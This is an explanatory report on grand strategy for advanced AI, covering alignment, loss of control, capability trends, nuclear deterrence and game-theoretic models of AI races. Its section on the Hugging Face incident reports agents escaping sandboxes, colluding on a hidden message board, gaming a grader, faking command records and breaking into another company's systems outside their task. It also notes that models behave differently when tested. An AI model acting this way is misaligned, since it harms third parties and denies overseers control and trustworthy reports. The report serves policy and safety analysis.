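# Grand strategy for advanced AI: how great powers might balance competition, restraint and the risk of losing control

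## What is at stake, and what would a strategy have to do?

Grand strategy is a state's overall theory of how to keep itself secure, combining military, economic and diplomatic means in one plan. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen concede that such plans have often been an illusion. They think what counts in practice is where a government puts its money and which incentives it sets.

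The argument for treating AI as a matter of grand strategy is that it affects every means of state power at once. Lonergan and Jensen point to how economies produce wealth, armies fight, states gather information and leaders conduct diplomacy. They add that private firms now hold many of the resources that matter, and that in 2025 the largest technology companies each spent more on AI infrastructure than most states spend on national security. Decisions about selling chips abroad or loosening safety rules at home therefore also affect security. The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy goes as far as to claim that AI "will decide the future of military power".

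Lonergan and Jensen conclude that China's progress in AI should worry Washington only if the gap between the two countries grows large enough to endanger the United States itself, and that nuclear deterrence makes this unlikely. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how capable AI becomes.

### AGI, superintelligence and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Writers draw the line in different places, but Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, find the same elements in most definitions: human-level performance or better, on tasks that matter, across a wide range, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and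 the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs, and they are clear that it remains a theoretical possibility. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as a label for AI in general, which is a much looser sense.)

Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many estimates have since shortened to within a decade. Much depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

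Compute is the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. Developers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Strategists care about compute because chips are physical goods that a state can count, withhold or bomb. Programs are harder to control because anyone who gets hold of one can copy it.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend, which is difficult partly because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central method, the developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and capable models often find unintended ways to raise it. Good scores are also weak evidence of why a model behaves as it does, since many different aims would produce the same behaviour in training.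 Those aims may lead to different behaviour only later, in conditions that training never covered. Testing is an imperfect safeguard because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the leading models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their operators did not intend, and the operators can no longer correct or stop them. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

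### Four dangers

Any strategy has to weigh at least four dangers.

The most familiar danger is that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. Racing does not reliably protect any state against this, because at most one party can win, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that the winner would be the United States.

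AI could also raise the risk of war between great powers. It shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and could tempt a weaker nuclear state to automate its launch decisions. Satellites can photograph missiles but can't show how capable a model is, so two governments could each believe they would win. A state that expects a rival's lead to grow may also prefer to attack while it still can.

Some scholars think this fear is overdone. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, since the attacker could not rehearse the strike and the defender could respond with decoys, random movement or other ways of delivering its weapons. He worries more that AGI would put biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups. But the danger may still be real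 even if Fearon is right about the technology. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief that a disarming strike is near could start a war just as well as a correct one.

Loss of control is the danger with the least precedent. A state that built an AI system it could not control would gain nothing, and the damage would extend beyond its borders.

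The last danger arises within the winning state. A president, company or agency that controls the most capable systems might need far less cooperation from soldiers, officials and taxpayers than past rulers did. Rendall and colleagues argue that an American monopoly, which some want as a guard against foreign tyranny, could also empower a dictator at home.

These dangers call for a strategy, not a list of separate tasks, because measures against one tend to worsen another. If a government fears its rival above all and tells its laboratories to hurry, they have less time for alignment. Haste also draws people and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes joint work on safety harder. It may even frighten the rival into an attack. If the government slows down for safety instead, the rival may not. Inspections could reassure both sides, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe,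 also writing in the collection, observe that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors would need to see military and economic secrets. Putting all advanced work into one guarded project would leave fewer places where a fatal mistake could happen, but it would give more power to whoever runs the project.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer or more dangerous. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI when states guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed. If racing leads to secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues expect, states would move faster but still have to guess at each other's progress.

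### How capable AI is in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon doubled about every four months on METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks.

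METR's update shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and a computer cannot check the choice of a research direction in that way.

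Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The correction mostly affects older models, whose horizons passed through that range.

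A more damaging objection rests on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from these data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam says little about Anthropic because it has not released comparably detailed data.

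METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that, on well-defined tasks, the company's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the change, and it attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with wide uncertainty. By simple arithmetic, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. Anthropic's published estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. METR's is higher because it counted models the company had not yet released.

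In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without people) less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress, though it has little confidence in that finding.

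But this faster pace would sustain itself only if each gain in AI brought the next one sooner without people doing part of the work, and at Anthropic people still do a lot of it. Its staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant and only to a small degree through fully autonomous work, though there are signs that this may soon change. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up as high as twelve times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. The main index also covers tasks that are easy to check, the kind models do best on.

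The evidence supports acceleration and counts against the claim that AI research already runs by itself. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how strongly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. A foreign government trying to estimate Anthropic's lead would be guessing from the same redacted report.

### The Hugging Face incident

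AI can escape its operators' control for a while without running its own research. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by running them as agents (programs that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) inside isolated environments called sandboxes. The agents got out, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Tens of thousands of agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software through one named flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the exercises are impossible. Agents that were stuck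 began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, which grew into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours the agents had found a way to compute the hidden codes without solving the exercises, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their logs and reject any code obtained the wrong way. They set out to fool this grader, and Wijk and colleagues judge that they attacked mainly to learn how it worked, and less to find answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that concern about the grader led many of them to continue. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

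Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway. One stopped, then resumed when another agent posted the word "GO". Others declined to take part. About 7% of the logs that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked records of commands. As far as the investigators could see, these fakes were all small trials.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published when the report appeared, describes these missed signals. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but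 OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. This delay matters for grand strategy because, if the target had been a rival state's network, that state would have had to decide what the intrusion meant before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The incident shows that current models, with safeguards reduced, can break through isolation that a leading laboratory had tested and trusted, and can cooperate in ways nobody ordered. Part of the failure looks avoidable. OpenAI had left off the protections it uses in its products. In its later tests, the ordinary ChatGPT setup cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. It also says that its monitoring, which did not cover these runs, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Those are the company's own findings after the fact, and researchers told Axios' *AI's agent containment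 problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other developers' agents, so the behaviour is not confined to one company.

The incident settles much less about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, got in each other's way, and left a record that investigators could read. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the logs, and could not rule out that it misled them. A much more capable system might hide its actions far better, or better training might remove the tendency before such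 a system exists. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", which seems fair as long as one remembers that it involved present-day models.

### Five strategies

Governments and their advisers have five main strategies to choose from.

- Win the race: stay so far ahead that no rival can dominate, and use part of the lead to make the technology safe.
- Deter by sabotage: threaten to disable any project that bids for dominance, so that no state dares to start one.
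- Mutual restraint: hold back from the most dangerous steps without a treaty, and give rivals reasons to do the same.
- Verified limits: agree to slow or stop the most dangerous development, with means for each party to check that the others comply.
- A shared project: build the most capable systems jointly, under common control, in place of rival national efforts.

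## Would the first state to build superintelligence dominate the rest?

Racing to win makes sense only if being first is very valuable, and rivals would have little reason to sabotage the leader otherwise. People who think it is that valuable usually argue that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this strictly, requiring that the state get its way across all levers of power indefinitely. A state that could win any battle but lost its edge after two years would not qualify, and neither would a state with by far the largest economy that still had to fear nuclear retaliation.

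### The argument for dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, the outcome depends heavily on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that took decades, many projects would advance together, since each could learn or steal from the others. If it took days, the project that started first would probably finish before any other had begun. He thought either outcome was possible if the change took months or years. A project that got far enough ahead could use its system's skill at research, hacking and persuasion to keep others from catching up.

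Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Going by the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum and AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, his case needs roughly the following to be true:

1. Developers build AGI.
2. AGI takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows about a year later.
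3. Superintelligence speeds up the rest of science and technology, so that a decade brings a century's worth of discoveries.
4. The leading state turns those discoveries into weapons before its rivals can respond, so that a lead of even months could be overwhelming.
5. The new weapons work against rivals that have nuclear arms.
6. No rival steals the AI system first.

Aschenbrenner, in his chapter on military power, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares the result of one state building superintelligence first to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology crushed a large Iraqi army.

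The claim about a century of discoveries has some support. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that pace is likely if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. This is a mild reason to trust the early steps of his argument more than the later ones, which depend on what governments and armies do.

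### When a small lead grows

Suppose two states develop AI along the same path, with one half a year behind the other. Whether the gap between them widens depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and let it grow as

dA/dt = kA^φ

The left side is the speed of progress. The constant k sets the general pace, and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback, so 1% more capability makes progress about φ% faster. Doubling A doubles the speed if φ is 1 and multiplies it by about 2.8 if φ is 1.5.

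If k = 1 a year and A = 1 at the start, then with φ = 1 capability grows exponentially (A = e^t), and a leader half a year ahead always has about 1.65 times the follower's capability. With φ = 1.5, A = 4/(2 − t)², and the same half-year lead produces a growing ratio. At year 1 the leader's capability is 4 and the follower's is 1.78, a ratio of 2.25. At year 1.9 they are 400 and 11, a ratio of 36. With φ below 1, the ratio shrinks over time.

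| Year | Ratio if φ = 0.5 | Ratio if φ = 1 | Ratio if φ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 36 |

The follower is half a year behind in every cell of this table. With φ = 1.5 it reaches 400 at year 2.4, six months after the leader did. The leader's head start therefore stays at six months, but during that period it is vastly more capable than the follower. The argument for dominance holds only if the leader does something in those six months that the follower can't undo.

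The ratio can also be large without a high φ. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI could be dangerous merely by making research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve. In the example above, that means k = 10 and φ = 1, and once both states are moving at that speed, a half-year lead produces a ratio of about 148.

The practical meaning of a ratio of 36 is also unclear, because capability has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which scale, if either, tracks military power.

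#### What sets φ

Ord, who writes r where this section writes φ, shows how economists arrive at a value. If AI does the research, the amount of research labour is the compute devoted to it times the efficiency of the AI, so labour grows with A. Two things work against it. Extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. In the standard model this gives

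φ = 1 + λ − β

where λ (at most 1) measures how much extra labour helps at any one time and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Feedback is explosive when λ is larger than β.

With φ = 1.5, the formula gives infinite capability at year 2. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. Chips, algorithms and training data all have limits, and capability would level off somewhere below them.

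Ord adds a less familiar reason, the "generation time", which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one. An infinite rise in two years would need infinitely many rounds of improvement. If each round took at least a week, there would be time for only about 104, and 104 finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large they are. Some rounds are short (an agent can rewrite its own software tools in seconds), but designing a new way of making chips may take decades. Ord therefore expects that growth could be faster than exponential for a while, as AI takes over from people and the rounds get shorter, and then settle into a very fast exponential before levelling off.

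With growth of that shape, the ratio between leader and follower would increase while the rounds were getting shorter, stay constant during the fast exponential, and shrink as the leader approached the ceiling. The follower would reach the same ceiling some months later unless the leader had used its time ahead to shut the follower out. A lead based on faster research alone would therefore be hard to sustain indefinitely, as the definition of a decisive advantage requires.

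#### Is φ above 1 today?

Probably not yet, on the best public estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute, which amounts to asking whether φ exceeds 1. They multiply three quantities:

- How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
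- How much better algorithms raise capability. They put this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
- How much one more point on that index raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more index point, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

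Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, but it isn't very reassuring. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they are noisy and the feedback may strengthen or weaken later. METR's later finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is consistent with stronger feedback, but a one-off increase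 in k would look much the same.

There are also reasons to expect the feedback to weaken. New algorithms may need more compute to test and to produce gains. AI may speed up only some parts of the research, in which case progress would surge until the slower parts held it back. Cunningham and colleagues also think that, in the near term, an acceleration is more likely in tasks that computers can check. A state could then have a huge lead in mathematics but only a modest one in the technologies its navy needs.

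### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even if one state pulled far ahead across the board, its rivals might still have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on the power of technologically stronger states over weaker ones. James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to an attacker's, and so on its economy. Nuclear-armed North Korea has a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. By the same logic, AI could make the American economy many times larger without making a nuclear-armed rival any safer to invade.

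To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or intercept them on the way. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a disarming strike has to hit almost all of the missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines at once, so that whatever survives cannot do unacceptable damage.

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. AI might greatly improve the sensors that listen for them, but an article in Lawfare notes that physics limits how much usable information engine noise can carry through churning seawater. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if submarines did become easy to detect at sea, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal, where no enemy fleet can follow.

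Mobile launchers may be hard to find, though they look more exposed because they stay on land. An attacker would have to combine data from huge numbers of sensors into one reliable picture, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that this may be too hard for any computer. Hacking the weapons also looks hard. Fearon thinks states can isolate their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

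He is even more doubtful about a leak-proof missile defence. An attacker can use hypersonic missiles that change course at random, and no intelligence can predict a random choice it has no information about. Warheads also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

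Any of these countermeasures might fail, but the attacker needs all of them to fail at once, in a strike it could never rehearse. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, even a strike that destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's arsenal would leave enough to do vast damage to the United States. A superintelligent adviser might put the odds of success at 99%, but a president would have no past cases to check that figure against.

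Critics answer that Fearon gives the defender too much time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, observes that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate. If the United States had fielded intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it might have been strongly tempted to strike. Automated military research could produce a similar gap. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, so the leader could build sensors, interceptors and missiles faster than a weaker rival could build countermeasures.

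The objection is serious, and defenders of deterrence accept part of it. In Rodriguez's write-up of the interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani grant that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapt. Fearon concedes that AI could weaken deterrence under today's force postures, and that restoring it might be costly and dangerous. But the objection holds only if the leader can build a lot of hardware quickly and secretly. A rival that noticed thousands of new interceptors being built would have time for at least the cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and keeping more of its weapons on the move.

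Fearon allows one exception. If AI could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers who control its weapons, he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. He considers this fanciful, and complains that there is no point in discussing policy if one may assume any power the laws of physics allow.

Even if Fearon is right, the leading AI state could still defeat countries that lack both nuclear weapons and a nuclear ally, and seize marginal territory that a nuclear rival wouldn't risk its cities to defend. Fearon likens a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. That rules out the conquest of Russia or China in most circumstances, but one state could still get its way on nearly everything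 else.

The leader may also choose not to use its advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States did not conquer the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and they attribute this to ethical and political constraints and norms. But this is one case, and a rival government would be unwise to rely on similar restraint.

### What shrinks a lead

A lead measured in months is only useful if it lasts long enough to act on, and several things tend to cut it short.

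The first state to build superintelligence might lose its lead through theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they fit in a file. A spy who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, in a passage Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a successful theft may never become public. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also argues that American security probably won't stop China from following technical progress inside American projects. If American security is that weak, an American lead is less likely to last, which weakens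 the argument for dominance.

Followers can also catch up legally by reading published research, hiring people, and studying how the leader's products behave. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. If the best of these trail the leading closed models by only a few months, a state with no frontier laboratory is only a few months behind too. But a few months matter more when progress is fast. Under φ = 1.5, a constant half-year lag corresponded to a ratio of 1.78 early on and 36 later, so followers may have kept up so far and still fall behind in an intelligence explosion. Ord makes the same point about a rival a few months behind, and thinks it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

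Compute is much harder to copy than a model. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15%. If China stole the best American model, it could run far fewer copies than the United States could and would have less compute for experiments to improve it. Segal thinks that if AI begins to improve itself and still needs this much computing power, the gap between the AI powers and their followers could widen, and middle powers might never catch up. He also notes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, so talent is less concentrated in the United States than chips are.

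The slowest part is turning ideas into weapons. A design for a drone swarm still needs factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of small decisions made by people who disagree with one another. Suppose a weapon takes five years to field and the follower is six months behind in AI. The follower will then have AI good enough to design the same weapon, or a defence against it, four and a half years before the leader can use it. For a lead of months to matter, AI would have to shorten production as well as research. Fearon suspects that AI may have its largest military effects by making a state's defence industry radically more efficient, but he thinks this depends more on good government than on the AI.

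A state that is only months ahead of rivals with well-protected nuclear forces is therefore unlikely to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Such an advantage becomes more plausible if φ is well above 1, if robots can build weapons nearly as fast as AI designs them, and if the leader keeps its secrets. Each condition could hold, but the argument for dominance depends on all three holding at once.

### Why the belief matters anyway

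Governments will act before this question is settled. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but they think other states might fear an American one enough to consider a preventive attack, even at the risk of nuclear war. Such a state would only have to think it likely enough that the advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Fear could also lead it to develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up.

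Foreign observers may see an American company as a threat even when Americans see it as just a company. Patell and Guest cite research on how China's military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Fearon's countermeasures could add to the fear, because a state that disperses its weapons for fear of a disarming strike may look to other states as if it is preparing one. Even if he is right that deterrence will hold, leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow will each have to guess whether the others believe it.

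## Why would states race if racing is dangerous?

A government can know that a race to superintelligence is dangerous and still join it, because it fears what will happen if it holds back and a rival doesn't. The standard account of this fear is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with safety at home, where a person can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe. States have few ways to protect themselves that don't threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet, British ministers saw a weapon with no purpose except attacking Britain. Jervis agrees that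 the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but he argues that the British often overlooked the threat their own navy posed.

Leaders make the dilemma worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions, because they then take any objection as proof that the objector has bad ones. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only aggressors had reason to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed and cited the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

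Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressive state for one with limited aims. British leaders made this mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and tried to conciliate him. The security dilemma explains why states that only want to be safe might race, but it is a poor guide to dealing with a state that wants to dominate. The two kinds of state can look alike from outside.

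### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

If two states would each race even when sure that the other would hold back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If each would hold back when sure that the other would too, they are in a trust dilemma, where a state races only because it expects the other to. The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

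Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think advocates of racing have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. They reject that model because racing also endangers the winner. Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2024) argue on similar grounds that the contest is a trust dilemma.

Whether states race depends heavily on how dangerous racing is, as a simple game shows. In the game, two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back.

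- If both restrain, each gets 4.
- If one races alone and wins, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If anyone races, there is a probability q that AI escapes control, and then everyone gets −10 instead.

A state that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q. The table gives the expected payoffs for four values of q.

| Outcome for one state | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
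| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.45 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

If racing carries no danger (q = 0), this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once q exceeds 1/15, or about 7%, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival (5 − 15q) falls below the payoff from mutual restraint (4), so restraint becomes the better reply to restraint. But racing remains the better reply to racing at every value of q below 1, because a state that restrains while its rival races runs the same risk of disaster and gives up its chance at a share of the prize.

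Above 1/15 the choice depends on trust. Let p be the probability that a state assigns to the other's restraint. Restraint is the better choice if

4p − 10q(1 − p) > p(5 − 15q) + (1 − p)(1 − 11q)

which simplifies to

p > (1 − q)/(14q)

A state that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe (q = 0.1) would hold back only if it were more than 64% confident that its rival would too. If it thought its rival only slightly more likely than not to hold back, it would race. At q = 0.2, the threshold falls to 29%. A greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but only if governments believe in the danger.

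#### What the game leaves out

The numbers are arbitrary, and some of the simplifications matter a good deal, such as the assumption that q is the same in every race. Two states racing each other would probably be more careless than one racing alone. If a lone racer ran a 10% risk and two racers a 20% risk, restraint would be better whatever the other did, because joining a rival's race would yield −1.2 and staying out −1. If the risks were 5% and 20%, each state would want to race only if the other did not. Game theorists call this Chicken, and Jervis notes that its players try to convince each other that they will never back down.

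The game also assumes that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose one government puts q at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will race even against a state it trusts completely. The second knows this, so it races too, despite its fears. The first government's complacency may be reasonable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list an argument that alignment research depends on having more capable models to study, in which case going slower might add little safety.

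Jervis thinks the security dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it is exploited, which here means getting a payoff of 0 for restraining alone. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. If nuclear deterrence would still protect a state that fell behind in AI, as Fearon expects, restraint is less risky. Raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence a state needs at q = 0.1 from 64% to 47%.

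Real states also deal with each other repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely, mutual restraint can last because a state that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. Jervis adds that states can split a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. This helps less if states believe that the winner of an AI race would dominate permanently, since the loser would have no later chance to retaliate.

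Finally, analysts can talk themselves into a race by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It worked through what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, then recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### How much safety would racers give up?

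Racing is usually a matter of degree. A laboratory can test its AI for another month or release it now, and formal models of technology races try to capture that choice. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

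A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, sets how much skill matters relative to recklessness. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When μ is close to 0, recklessness decides it, and every team drops its precautions altogether.

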